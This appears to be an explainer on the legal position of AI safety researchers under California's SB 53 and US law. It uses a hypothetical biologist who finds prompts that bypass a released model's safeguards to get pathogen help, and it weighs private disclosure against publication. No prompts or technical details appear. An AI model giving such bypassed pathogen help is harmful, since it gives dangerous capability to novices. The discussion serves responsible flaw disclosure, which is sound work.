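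More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting protections for AI researchers. That October, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because their main problem was companies closing their accounts, which copyright law does not control. In 2025, Longpre and others proposed standard reports for AI flaws, and that June Bommasani and colleagues endorsed researcher protections. SB 53 contains no such protections. A developer can adopt its own policy for researchers, but it can also withdraw the policy or limit it to people it has invited.

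### A researcher gets a released model to help with a pathogen

Suppose a university biologist with a paid account finds a series of prompts that makes a released model give novices real help with a dangerous pathogen. She stores the answers securely and never makes the pathogen.

She has probably not committed a hacking offense. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not break the federal hacking law merely by misusing authorized access. She has probably broken the terms of service, so the developer could close her account or, less plausibly, sue her for breach of contract.

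Someone who finds prompts that bypass a model's safeguards should usually send them privately to the developer first, so the company can try to block them before criminals learn the method. The company has no general duty to reply, repair the safeguard or inform California, because nobody has been hurt. But her warning would make it hard for the company to claim later that any misuse was unforeseeable. She should probably contact other developers too, since Bommasani and colleagues note that a method for bypassing one model's safeguards often works on others.

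If the developer does nothing, she can tell an authority. Anyone can use California's form for reporting critical safety incidents, but her finding is not such an incident, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to review reports from the public. The attorney general might be more interested if the developer had claimed that its safeguards prevented this kind of help, because the claim could be deceptive. California law bars most lawsuits over statements made to prompt an official investigation. That protection would not require the developer to restore her account, and SB 53's whistleblower rules do not cover her.

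Publishing puts more pressure on the developer and lets other scientists check the result, but it also tells attackers that the method exists. The First Amendment strongly protects a researcher's account of what failed and how she tested it. Publishing complete prompts and pathogen instructions would carry more legal risk, although the federal offence of distributing weapons information applies only if she intends the information to be used for a crime or knows that a particular recipient plans to use it for one. She could publish the finding and give the working details only to people who can repair the safeguard or verify her work. If she had signed a confidentiality agreement in return for early access to the model, she would need to check whether it allowed even this limited disclosure.

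If the model's weights were open, she would have no account to lose, but the developer could not repair the copies people had already downloaded. Telling the developer privately would help mainly with its next model, and a published method would keep working on the old one indefinitely. She would therefore have a stronger reason to warn the government early, and to withhold the prompts permanently rather than for the few weeks or months a repair usually takes.
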